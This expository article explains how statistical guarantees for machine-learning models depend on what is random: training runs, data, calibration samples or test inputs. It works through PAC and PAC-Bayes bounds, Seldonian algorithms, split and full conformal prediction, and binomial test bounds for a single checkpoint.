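# Probability over training runs and probability over inputs in guarantees for learned models

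## Two sources of chance: the training run and the input

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than hand-written rules. A developer runs a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program does well on examples. Nobody can therefore simply read the finished model to see where it will fail, so developers, customers and regulators rely on statistical guarantees instead. These give a failure rate and, in careful cases, the conditions under which it holds.

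When a developer says that a system fails once in a thousand cases, the randomness behind that number could come from the input or from training. Some inputs are harder than others, and nobody knows which will arrive next. Training also involves chance and could have produced a different model. The developer may have tested one finished model on many inputs, trained many models and pooled their failures, or relied on a theorem about what training produces on average. Any of these can honestly yield "one in a thousand", but the customer gets one model, and only the first method measures that model's failure rate directly.

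The *training procedure* is everything that turns data and random numbers into a model: the architecture, the optimiser, the settings and the rule for when to stop. The *seed* is the number that fixes the programmed randomness, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A *training run* is one execution of the procedure. A *checkpoint* is one saved set of weights, and the checkpoint of interest is the one that goes into use. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that a seed does not fix the hardware and software of a run, so two runs from the same seed can still end in different models.

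Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, put this into notation. A training algorithm A is a function that takes a data set and a seed and returns a model f. Hold f fixed, and let R(f) be the probability that f fails on an input from some stated distribution. (Luo and Barber allow any measure of loss; scoring a failure as 1 and a success as 0 turns the expected loss into a failure probability.) Before training, though, f is itself random, because the data and the seed are, and so R(f) is a random number. Its mean is the failure rate of the procedure:

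R(A) = E[R(f)]

R(f) is used to evaluate a model, and R(A) to evaluate an algorithm. Luo and Barber rightly complain that people confuse the two. For example, a paper might claim that logistic regression does well on some problem when its only evidence is a test of one fitted model.

R(f) and R(A) are close on average if training is stable enough. Suppose that dropping any one training example changes the outcome on a fresh input, from success to failure or back, with probability at most β. For a training procedure without a random seed, Luo and Barber show that the average gap between R(f) and R(A) is then at most 2nβ, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, this bound keeps the gap under 0.001 only if β is below 5 in 100 million. This is a strong assumption, and Luo and Barber note that even fairly simple algorithms are often far less stable.

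### Runs as rows, inputs as columns

We can picture a table with a row for every run the procedure could produce and a column for every input. A cell holds 1 if that run's model fails on that input, and 0 otherwise. The full table would be far too large to write out, so here is a small example. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) invented its numbers in *Modelling software design diversity* for programs that different teams might write. Here the rows are training runs instead of programs, and the last column is calculated from the original figures.

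| Run (its probability) | x1 (0.99) | x2 (0.001) | x3 (0.004) | x4 (0.0045) | x5 (0.0005) | Row average, R(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (0.1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0055 |
| Run 2 (0.2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0085 |
| Run 3 (0.4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0085 |
| Run 4 (0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Column average, θ(x) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | R(A) = 0.0058 |

The numbers in brackets at the top are the probabilities of the inputs. Averaging a row with these weights gives one model's failure rate. Averaging a column, weighted by the probabilities of the runs, gives θ(x), the share of runs that fail on that input. The bottom right corner averages over both runs and inputs to give the procedure's failure rate, 0.0058. No run in the table has that failure rate. There is a 60% chance of getting a model with a higher failure rate, and a 30% chance of getting one whose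 failure rate is less than one eleventh of 0.0058.

The column average goes back to Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee treated each version as a random draw from a population of programs, and the input as a second random draw. They distinguished the failure probability of one particular program from its mean over the population, and compared this to the distinction between one hardware device and all devices of its type. People want to know the reliability of a particular device, and usually predict it from tests on others.

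The main result of the Eckhardt–Lee model is that independently written versions do not fail independently, because some inputs are hard for most teams. In the toy table, if a randomly chosen run fails on a random input, a second, independently chosen run has about a 64% chance of failing on the same input, compared with 0.58% over all inputs.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, noticed a precise duality in this model between the choice of input and the choice of program. The same argument therefore applies to the rows of the table. When runs differ in quality, one failure is evidence of a bad run, so the probability of a second failure by the same model is higher than R(A). In the toy table it rises only from 0.0058 to about 0.0080, but the effect can be large in other cases.

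A real table of this kind exists for hand-written programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile task and ran all of them on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) calculates an average failure rate of 0.000702 from these data, or about 702 failures per program. The median program failed only 97 times, about a seventh of the average, and the worst program produced half of all the failures. These results show how poorly an average can describe any one member of a population, even when every member has passed the same kind of acceptance test, but they are not evidence about how much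 training runs differ.

If one trained model will be delivered, the relevant quantity is its average performance over inputs; if the training algorithm will be delivered, it is the average over both training runs and inputs. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, sorts the statistical questions of machine learning into nine. Eight concern a single application and are defined by three choices: whether to study a finished classifier or the algorithm that builds it, whether to estimate accuracy or pick the better of two, and whether data are plentiful or scarce. The ninth asks which algorithm does better across many applications.

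Dietterich illustrates the first choice with two examples. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and builds it into every unit, so it needs to know how good that classifier is. A company that sells a junk-mail filter which keeps relearning from each user's mail is selling the learning algorithm, so it needs to know the average over training runs. Someone who must certify one checkpoint, like the blood-cell company, needs to know how good that particular model is.

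With plenty of data, the blood-cell question is easy to answer with a *held-out test*, which counts the model's errors on examples kept out of both training and the choice of model. With little data, Dietterich observes, people often answer the question about the algorithm instead and treat the answer as if it were about the model. In *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023) show how misleading this can be. They simulated 1,000 small data sets, fitted a linear regression to each, and compared the fitted model's true error with the cross-validation estimate, which comes from repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The averages were close, at 0.851 and 0.859, but across data sets the two were almost independent, so a good cross-validation score was hardly any sign that the model at hand was better than usual. Conversely, Luo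 and Barber prove that limited data can make it impossible to estimate R(A) reliably even where R(f) is easy to estimate.

### Two procedures with the same average

In a hypothetical example, every model that training procedure A produces fails on 1 input in 1,000. Procedure B almost always produces a perfect model, but one run in 1,000 produces a model that fails on every input. Averaged over training runs and inputs, the failure rates are R(A) = 1 × 0.001 and R(B) = 0.001 × 1, which are equal, so a guarantee about this average holds for both procedures or for neither.

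If we deploy one untested model from A and one from B on a million inputs each, the expected number of failures is 1,000 for each model. The actual number will be near 1,000 for the model from A, but either zero or a million for the model from B.

Whether A or B is worse depends on the kind of harm. Popov and colleagues separate two cases. If each failure does a fixed amount of harm and the harms add up, the average failure rate determines the expected total, so A and B are equally good. If the aim is to get through T uses without a single failure, the probability of success is the average over runs of (1 − R(f))^T, which depends on the whole distribution of R(f). For 3,000 uses, this probability is about 5% under A and 99.9% under B.

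The same arithmetic applies to testing before deployment. A model from A has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random test inputs without a failure, and its failure rate is still 0.001 if it does. One input is enough to test a model from B, because a bad model fails on it and a model that passes is perfect. Retraining is far less informative about B. Someone who ran the procedure another 100 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no bad run, and even a bad run among the hundred would provide no information about the model they already had.

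B is a caricature, of course. A model that fails on everything would not survive its first demonstration. So how bad can a single model plausibly be, given only the average? Markov's inequality answers this, and the argument is short. If a share s of the runs have a failure rate of t or more, those runs alone contribute at least s × t to the average. Hence

s ≤ R(A) / t

With an average of 0.001 and t = 0.01, up to 10% of runs can have a failure rate of 0.01 or more. This limit is reached if one run in ten produces a model that fails on 1 input in 100 and the other runs produce models that never fail. The average is again 0.001, and the customer has a one-in-ten chance of getting a model ten times worse than advertised. This is a more realistic worry than B because the bad model can look fine at first. It has a 37% chance of getting through 100 test inputs without a failure, though 3,000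 inputs would almost certainly reveal at least one.

For the average alone to guarantee that at most 1% of runs are such runs, it would have to be at most 0.0001. At t = 0.001 the inequality gives a bound of 100%, which is uninformative, but no lower bound would hold for procedure A, where every run is exactly at the average. In actual populations, the share can be much smaller than the bound. For the programs that Knight and Leveson tested, the average would have allowed up to 70% of the versions to fail at a rate of 0.001 or more, and 4 of the 27 did.

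### Other draws, and shift

A reported figure can depend on more than the seed and the input. Dietterich lists four sources of variation: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, the internal randomness of the algorithm, and wrong labels in the test set. Luo and Barber's R(A) averages over fresh training data as well as a fresh seed, so a developer who retrains ten times on the same data with ten new seeds is estimating only the average over seeds for that dataset. *Signal and Noise* (2025) separately measures how benchmark scores vary with the starting weights, with the order of the training data, and from one checkpoint to the next within a single run.

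The test sample is also random. Nobody observes a whole row of the table, so any measured R(f) is an estimate from the inputs in the test sample. Some methods need another sample, the calibration data, to set a threshold after training, and a different sample would have given a different threshold.

Language models add one more, since they usually generate an answer by random sampling and may fail on a question once and succeed the next time. The cells of the table then hold probabilities in place of zeros and ones, and R(f) averages over the sampled answers as well as the inputs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's score on a random question into these two parts:

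total variance = data variance + prediction variance

The data variance comes from questions differing in difficulty, and the prediction variance from the model giving different answers to the same question. Asking each question many times and averaging the results reduces the prediction variance but not the data variance. The data variance can be large even when answers are not sampled. On 100 true-or-false questions, the score of a model that is right about half the time has a standard deviation of 5 questions, so another model's score of 52 against its 50 is very weak evidence that the other model is better. Wang counts training seeds as another possible source of noise, and warns that rerunning everything on one fixed set of questions never reveals the variation due to the questions.

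All of these averages also depend on how often each input occurs. *Shift* is a difference between the distribution of inputs in training and the distribution in use. It changes the weights on the table's columns but leaves the cells the same. In the toy table, run 4 is the best, with a failure rate of 0.0005, because the only input it gets wrong is rare. Suppose that in use x5 occurs 5% of the time, at the expense of x1, which no run gets wrong. Run 4 now fails 5% of the time and is the worst of the four, while the other three failure rates are unchanged. A training procedure can also return models that score equally on the original distribution but differently on a new one, a condition known as underspecification. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the reliability of ordinary software is likewise always relative to a particular environment, and may differ considerably from one user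 to the next.

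## Reading a theoretical guarantee: what its probabilities range over

Many theorems about learned models contain two probabilities, one inside the other. The inner one is usually a failure rate over inputs. The outer one ranges over something that was random before or during training: the training data, the seed, a calibration sample, or a random draw of the model itself. To rely on such a theorem, a reader has to know what is random in it, what is fixed, and what can happen when the bound fails. The last point matters because most theorems put no limit on how bad that case can be.

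### One training sample, one model

The standard form comes from *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984:

with probability at least 1 − δ over training samples, R(f) ≤ ε

"Approximately correct" refers to the failure rate ε, and "probably" refers to the *confidence parameter* δ, the maximum allowed probability that the bound is false. R(f) describes the one model that training produced, so the bound concerns that checkpoint and not R(A).

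The simplest PAC bound takes only a few lines to derive. Before seeing any data, we fix a finite list H of models. Training then returns some model from the list that makes no mistakes on n training examples, which are independent draws from the distribution the model will meet in use. Consider a bad model on the list, one with a failure rate above ε. It gets a single example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all n of them with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The list holds at most |H| bad models, so the chance that any of them survives all n examples is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

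ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a list of 2^100 models, with δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, ln|H| is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so the bound is 73.9/10,000, or about 0.7%.

Only the 10,000 examples are random here. The input distribution and the list are fixed, and the list must be chosen before seeing the data, so a developer who shortens it afterward cannot use the smaller |H|. The bound does not depend on the seed, because it holds for every model on the list at once, however training picks among those that fit the data. A developer could train with a thousand seeds on the same data, keep any model without training errors, and still claim the 0.7%, which few guarantees allow.

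The bound is false for up to 1% of training samples. In those cases R(f) could be as high as 1, and the training results would not reveal this, because the training error would still be zero.

### What the average over runs can be

A PAC bound also limits R(A), though not by much. With probability at least 1 − δ the failure rate is at most ε, and otherwise it may be as high as 1. The average is therefore at most

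ε + δ − εδ

Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, gives this argument for methods that output a set of answers, but it applies to any PAC statement. Suppose the target is one failure in a million and the theorem uses δ = 0.05, the conventional value in statistics. Nearly all of the bound on the average failure rate then comes from δ, and the bound is slightly over 5%, about 50,000 times the target.

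A small δ requires little extra data, because it enters the bound through a logarithm. With the list of 2^100 models, a failure rate of one in a million takes about 72 million examples at δ = 0.05 and about 83 million at δ = 0.000001, so making δ 50,000 times smaller requires about 15% more data.

The sum ε + δ is also a worst case, in which every unlucky sample yields a model that always fails. The finite-list bound rules this out, because it holds for every δ at the same time. The chance that R(f) exceeds (ln|H| + t)/n is at most e^(−t), and adding up this tail gives

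R(A) ≤ (ln|H| + 1) / n

In the example this is 0.70%, compared with 1.7% from ε + δ. A theorem that gives a curve of bounds is thus much more informative than a certificate that quotes one point on it, because a reader who sees only that point has to assume the worst case for the rest of the curve.

### PAC-Bayes bounds: a new model for every prediction

A plain list is hopeless for neural networks. With a billion weights of 16 bits each, ln|H| is about 11 billion, so the bound stays above 100% until the training set has more than 11 billion examples. *PAC-Bayes* bounds, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, replace the size of the list with a measure of how much training changed the model. The developer fixes a probability distribution P over models before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over training samples,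 for every Q at once:

average of R(f) over Q ≤ average training error over Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on models to which P assigns low probability. The bound is valid for any P chosen without using the data, so P doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs, even though it is called a prior. A poor choice of P only makes the bound loose.

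The left-hand side is the average failure rate over Q, which is the failure rate of a system that draws a new network from Q for each prediction. Hardly anyone deploys such a system. An engineer who draws one network and ships it faces a smaller version of the problem in the table of runs and inputs, because that network's failure rate can be much higher than the average. By Markov's inequality, an average of 1% over Q allows a tenth of the draws to fail on 10% of inputs.

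One solution is to take a majority vote over the networks in Q. The vote can be wrong only when at least half of Q is wrong, so its failure rate is at most twice the average. The resulting predictor is fixed, but it is an ensemble rather than a single checkpoint. Another solution is to derandomise the bound. Paul Viallard and colleagues, among others, have developed practical versions for neural networks, which they call disintegrated bounds. In the basic version, ln(Q(f)/P(f)), calculated for the network actually drawn, replaces KL(Q‖P), and the left-hand side becomes R(f) for that network. This approach is clearly better for certifying a checkpoint, though it changes the meaning of δ, which now covers an unlucky draw of the network as well as an unlucky training sample.

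### Current bounds for large language models

For language models the list has made a comeback, in a form that rewards compression. Rather than give every model an equal share of δ, one can give a model that compresses to S bits a share of roughly 2^(−S). S × ln 2 then replaces ln|H|, and a network that compresses well gets a good bound no matter how many weights it has. Allowing for training errors, the gap between training error and R(f) is at most about

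√((S ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this idea to prove the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, meaning bounds better than random guessing. Their models had up to 849 million parameters, and n was the number of training documents. In a second paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi's group counted tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and predicts) instead of documents. Training sets contain far more tokens than documents, so the group could compress the models less and still prove non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model in actual use. In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bounds by accounting for the variance of the loss, and concluded that the guaranteed gap shrinks as models and data grow together.

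The δ in these results covers the draw of the training text. The seed needs no separate allowance, for the same reason as before. The bounds apply to the compressed version of the model, and they limit its error in predicting the next token, not the chance that it gives a user dangerous advice. Because tokens in a document depend on one another, the token-level bounds take each context as it occurs in the training set and average only over the tokens that could have come next. They therefore don't cover new contexts, such as a user's prompt.

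They are also far too loose to certify small failure rates. With ten million documents, the formula above gives a gap of 10 percentage points for a model that compresses to about 36 kilobytes. For a gap of 0.1 percentage points, the model would have to compress to fewer than 30 bits. These bounds help explain why huge networks generalise at all, but a test on fresh data gives a much tighter certificate.

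### Seldonian algorithms

In 2019 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a class of methods in the journal *Science* that build the guarantee into the training algorithm. They called them *Seldonian algorithms*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines unacceptable behaviour through a function g, which is positive if a model behaves unacceptably, for example if its predictions treat two groups of students too differently. The user also picks δ. The algorithm a, given data D, must then satisfy

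Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the data given to the algorithm. Any averaging over inputs happens inside g. A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data in two, uses one part to find a promising candidate, and uses the other to test whether g is at most zero with enough confidence. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe.

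The guarantee of a Seldonian algorithm counts returning no model as safe. This convention is sensible, but it means that δ limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe model, not the fraction of returned models that are unsafe. Suppose the safety requirement is so demanding that every candidate is unsafe, and the safety test wrongly passes 5% of them. The algorithm then returns an unsafe model 5% of the time and no model otherwise. This satisfies the guarantee with δ = 0.05, yet every model it returns is unsafe. In general, the share of returned models that are unsafe can be as high as δ divided by the probability of returning a model. A user therefore needs to know how often the algorithm returns no model, and a certificate that omits this is hard to interpret.

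### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not try to show that a model is accurate. It lets the model answer with a set, such as "between 40 and 52", and makes the set large enough that the truth rarely falls outside. A failure is a true answer outside the set, and *coverage* is the probability that the truth is inside. The most common version is the split method. In its general form, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present it, the steps are:

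1. Train a model on one part of the data, and do not touch it again.
2. For each of n calibration examples that played no part in training, calculate a score that is large when the example does not fit the model. For a numerical prediction, this can be the distance between prediction and truth.
3. Choose a target failure rate α, sort the scores from small to large, and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This score is the threshold q.
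4. For a new input, return every answer whose score would be at most q. With the distance score, this is the prediction plus or minus q.

The proof uses the fact that if the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 91st smallest calibration score, and the new score is at or below it with probability 91/101, or just over 90%. The intervals are valid however bad the model is, but a terrible model's intervals are very wide.

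This is a *marginal guarantee*, which averages over both the calibration sample and the new input. But a developer calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for every customer. That threshold has a fixed coverage, which may be above or below 90%. A *training-conditional guarantee* ensures that this coverage is high enough for all but a small share of training or calibration samples.

For the split method, the distribution of the realised coverage is known exactly if there are no ties between scores. The model is fixed, so the calibration scores are independent draws from a single distribution. Replacing each score with the probability that a new score would be smaller turns the scores into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The realised coverage is then the 91st smallest of 100 uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution. With 1,000 calibration examples,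 the threshold is the 901st smallest score and the distribution is Beta(901, 100).

| Calibration examples | Distribution of realised coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 90.0% | 0.9 points | about one in a million |

Both rows satisfy the same marginal guarantee. With 100 examples, though, about 45% of calibration samples produce a threshold that covers less than 90% of future cases, and one in eighteen produces one that covers less than 85%.

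Choosing a higher threshold can guarantee at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. Hulsman gives the exact rule, which takes the 96th score out of 100 instead of the 91st, or the 916th out of 1,000 instead of the 901st. Statisticians have known versions of this rule since 1941, when Samuel Wilks worked out how to choose two observations in a sample so that, with a stated confidence, a stated share of the population lies between them. Hulsman also works out the average coverage that such a rule implies. The general ε + δ argument guarantees an average of only 85.5% when coverage is at least 90% with 95% confidence. The split method with 100 examples achieves an average of 95%, because when its threshold gives less than 90% coverage, the shortfall is usually small.

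Marginal coverage holds if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Training-conditional coverage needs independent draws from one distribution, because without independence a whole batch of calibration data could be skewed in the same way, and a larger batch would not help. Calibration data also become unsuitable if they have already been used for another purpose. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that even choosing between two trained models by their error on the calibration set invalidates the marginal guarantee.

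A training-conditional guarantee still averages over inputs. Coverage of 90% can mean full coverage for nine tenths of users and none for the rest. If the groups are known in advance, each can have its own threshold, calibrated on that group's examples, so the first row of the table applies to a group with only 100 examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage for every individual input under all distributions must return intervals of infinite expected length.

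### Methods that use all the data for training

The split method reserves part of the data for calibration, so it can't train on that part. Several alternatives avoid this loss. For each possible answer to the new input, *full conformal prediction* adds the input with that answer to the training data, retrains, and keeps the answer if its score is not unusually large compared with the other examples' scores. *Jackknife+* trains n models, each with a different example left out, and uses each model's error on its missing example as that example's score. *CV+* does the same but leaves out one of K groups of examples at a time.

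Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, asked which of these methods guarantee anything about coverage for the training set at hand. The table shows which guarantees hold for any data distribution and any learning algorithm, except that the average guarantees for full conformal, jackknife+ and CV+ require an algorithm that ignores the order of the examples.

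| Method | Models to train | Guaranteed average coverage | Failure rate for all but a share δ of training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 1 | 1 − α | at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/2n), with n calibration examples |
| Full conformal | one for each answer tried | 1 − α | no guarantee |
| Jackknife+ | n | 1 − 2α | no guarantee |
| CV+ | K | 1 − 2α − √(2/n) | at most 2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m), with m examples per group |

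The difference comes from whether the scores are independent. In the split method, they are independent once the model is fixed, so a large sample of them gives a reliable threshold. The same is true within each group in CV+. In jackknife+, each example helps train the models that score the others, so all the scores can be misleading together.

Bian and Barber design a contrived learning algorithm to show that this can go wrong. It divides the inputs into equally likely, numbered groups. The prediction for an input depends on the sum of the group numbers of all the *other* examples, modulo the number of groups. If the remainder falls in roughly the lowest tenth of its range (for α = 0.1), the prediction is absurd, and otherwise it is harmless. For a new input, the other examples are exactly the training set, so the remainder is the same for every new input. It varies across the training examples,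 and most of them get harmless predictions and small scores. About one training set in ten therefore leads to a small threshold around an absurd prediction, and nearly every interval misses. The remaining training sets give almost full coverage, so the average is the guaranteed 90%.

The finite-sample theorem is weaker than this description suggests. Its lower bound on the share of disastrous training sets is α − 6√(ln n/n). For α = 0.1, this is negative until n reaches about 38,000, and at a million examples it is 7.8%. Nobody would use such an algorithm, so Bian and Barber also ran a simulation with ordinary, almost unregularised linear regression on 500 training examples, and measured each method's failure rate in each of 200 repetitions. Split and CV+ stayed close to or below the target of 10% throughout. Full conformal and jackknife+ did too when the inputs had 125, 250 or 1,000 dimensions.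 With 500 dimensions, as many as there were examples, both often failed far more than 10% of the time. Regression is known to be unstable at that point, and small changes in the data produce very different models.

CV+ shows the opposite mismatch, because it has a guarantee but behaved much better than guaranteed. In the same simulation it used 20 groups of 25 examples, for which the theorem with δ = 0.05 guarantees only that the failure rate is below 89%. A method can therefore behave well even when its guarantee is weak or missing.

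Bian and Barber suspected that stability was the missing condition, and Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, proved it. Let β be the average change in a prediction when m further examples join the training set. If β is small for some large m, both full conformal and jackknife+ have a training-conditional guarantee, provided one widens the intervals slightly, by a margin γ. For jackknife+, the failure rate is below

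α + 3√(ln(1/δ) / (2 min(n, m))) + 2(2β/γ)^(1/3)

for all but a share 3δ + (2β/γ)^(1/3) of training sets.

Because of the cube root, (2β/γ)^(1/3) is small only when β is far smaller than γ. Suppose that n and m are both 10,000, δ is 0.01, and we want this term to be 0.01. Then β must be no more than a two-millionth of γ, so doubling the training set must hardly change the predictions. Under these conditions, a target failure rate of 10% becomes a guaranteed rate of at most about 16.6% for at least 96% of training sets. The split method with 10,000 calibration examples guarantees at most about 11.5% for 99% of them, without assuming stability.

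Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms*, later improved the bounds for algorithms where changing one training example never shifts any prediction by more than a constant divided by n. For ridge regression, a regularised linear method that meets this condition, their excess over α shrinks like 1/√n, compared with n^(−1/5) in Liang and Barber's result. Halving the excess therefore takes 4 times as much data under their bound and 32 times as much under Liang and Barber's. But their bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is useless for a network with more parameters than training examples.

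*Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (Amann, 2025) makes much weaker assumptions. The score of a new example must not grow without bound as n increases, and the effect of a single training example on that score must vanish. In the limit, slightly widened full conformal sets then reach at least their nominal coverage for almost every training set. The result holds for all α at once, so a user may pick α after seeing the data. But the result is asymptotic, so it gives no numerical guarantee for a training set of, say, 5,000 examples. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, a 2026 paper on data that arrive in a stream, still requires vanishing instability for its full conformal results.

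These guarantees therefore depend on proving that the algorithm is stable. Mathematicians can do this for ridge regression and for averages over many resampled training sets, but not for most modern algorithms. Testing can't replace a proof, because any assumption-free test for certifying stability has little more power than guessing, according to a theorem by Kim and Barber that Liang and Barber cite. Differential privacy, a stronger kind of stability that developers can build into training, is an exception that a later section discusses. For certifying a large neural network, the split method is the better choice when there is calibration data to spare.

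A shift in the input distribution weakens these guarantees further. If a developer knows how much more or less likely each input has become, they can weight the calibration examples in the split method to match. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, show that this restores average coverage but makes the realised coverage more variable, because a few heavily weighted examples determine the threshold. The main error term in their bound is proportional to the largest weight. If some inputs become ten times as likely as before, keeping that term the same size takes about a hundred times as much calibration data.

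### What δ means once the data are in

Suppose a developer has trained a model and calculated a bound ε on its failure rate, with δ = 0.05. The training sample and the model are now fixed, so the failure rate is either below ε or not. Statisticians have argued for almost a century about what the 95% refers to in such cases.

Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, took the 95% to describe the method. Before the data arrive, the method has at least a 95% chance of producing a true bound. Once the data are in, no probability attaches to the particular bound. The guarantee is still useful to a regulator who receives certificates from many developers, each with its own independent data, because the regulator can expect at most 5% of the certificates to be false. This holds only if the regulator sees all of them. If developers quietly discard the data sets that gave bad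 results, the share of false certificates among the rest can be much higher.

A Bayesian would object that the regulator has to decide about this model, and so needs the probability that its bound is false given the observed data. That probability can be far from δ, as the safety test of a Seldonian algorithm shows. Suppose the test passes 5% of unsafe candidates and 80% of safe ones. If half of all candidates are safe, a model that has passed is unsafe with a probability of about 6%. If only one candidate in a hundred is safe, the probability is 86%, even though the test and δ are the same. The regulator wants the Bayesian answer, but it depends on the share of safe candidates, which for a new kind of model may be little more than a guess. Neyman developed his approach to avoid such guesses.

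A third objection, which goes back to Ronald Fisher, does not need a prior. Sometimes the data show that a case belongs to a *recognisable subset* in which the method does much better or worse than its stated probability. In a classic example, two measurements fall independently and uniformly within half a unit of an unknown value, and we report the interval between them. The interval contains the value half the time, when the measurements fall on opposite sides of it. If they are more than half a unit apart, which happens in a quarter of cases, they must be on opposite sides, so the interval is certain to contain the value. In the other three quarters, the interval contains the value only a third of the time. Once we have seen the measurements, it would be unreasonable to keep reporting 50%.

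Bian and Barber's clock is a recognisable subset of the same kind. Where the hand stops depends only on the training data, so anyone who knows the algorithm can calculate it and see, before the first prediction, when nearly every interval will miss. It would then be unreasonable to claim 90% coverage. Bad luck is harder to detect in the split method, because someone who knows nothing about the scores cannot tell a lucky threshold from an unlucky one. But a developer who has calibrated ten similar models and always found a threshold near 5 has good reason to be suspicious of a threshold of 3, despite the theorem's guarantee.

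In practice, this dispute matters much less when δ is small. If a recognisable subset has probability p, the chance that the bound is false within it is at most δ/p. In a subset with probability 0.05, every bound could be false if δ = 0.05, but at most one in 50,000 could be false if δ = 0.000001.

Similarly, if a bound fails with probability at most δ under every data distribution, then for a Bayesian with any prior, the probability that the bound is false, given the data, must average at most δ over the data sets that might have come up. With δ = 0.05, the bound could still be more likely false than true after up to one data set in ten. With δ = 0.000001, a Bayesian would expect at most one data set in a thousand to leave even a 0.1% probability that the bound is false.

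## Testing or proving a property of one trained model

A developer who has fresh data can avoid most of these difficulties by testing the finished checkpoint. Once training has stopped, f is a fixed function that fails on a fresh input with probability R(f), so testing it on independent inputs is like tossing a coin with that bias. This holds whether the developer trained once or a thousand times, and even if most runs of the same procedure produce terrible models. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves the resulting bound on R(f) for every classifier and every input distribution. Langford notes that the only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are independent draws from that distribution.

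### The binomial bound and the 3/m rule

Suppose the model fails on k of m test inputs. If its failure rate is p, the probability of seeing k or fewer failures is

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) p^j (1 − p)^(m − j)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of m. This probability falls as p rises. The upper bound on R(f) is the largest p for which it is still at least δ. If the true failure rate is above the bound, the test must have produced one of its luckiest results, and that happens with probability at most δ. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934.

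With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − p)^m. Setting it equal to δ gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/m) ≤ ln(1/δ) / m

For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/m. Doctors use the same rule, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication. The table shows the bounds for a test of 3,000 inputs.

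| Failures in 3,000 inputs | Observed rate | Upper bound, δ = 0.05 | Upper bound, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.22% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% | 0.44% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 0.67% |

Here δ is a probability over draws of the test set, not over training runs. The formula ln(1/δ)/m is the finite-list bound from the previous section for a list of one model, where ln|H| is zero. Training without errors on 10,000 examples gave a bound of 0.7% for a list of 2^100 models, whereas 10,000 failure-free test inputs give 0.05% at the same confidence. However, the developer can't train on those test inputs.

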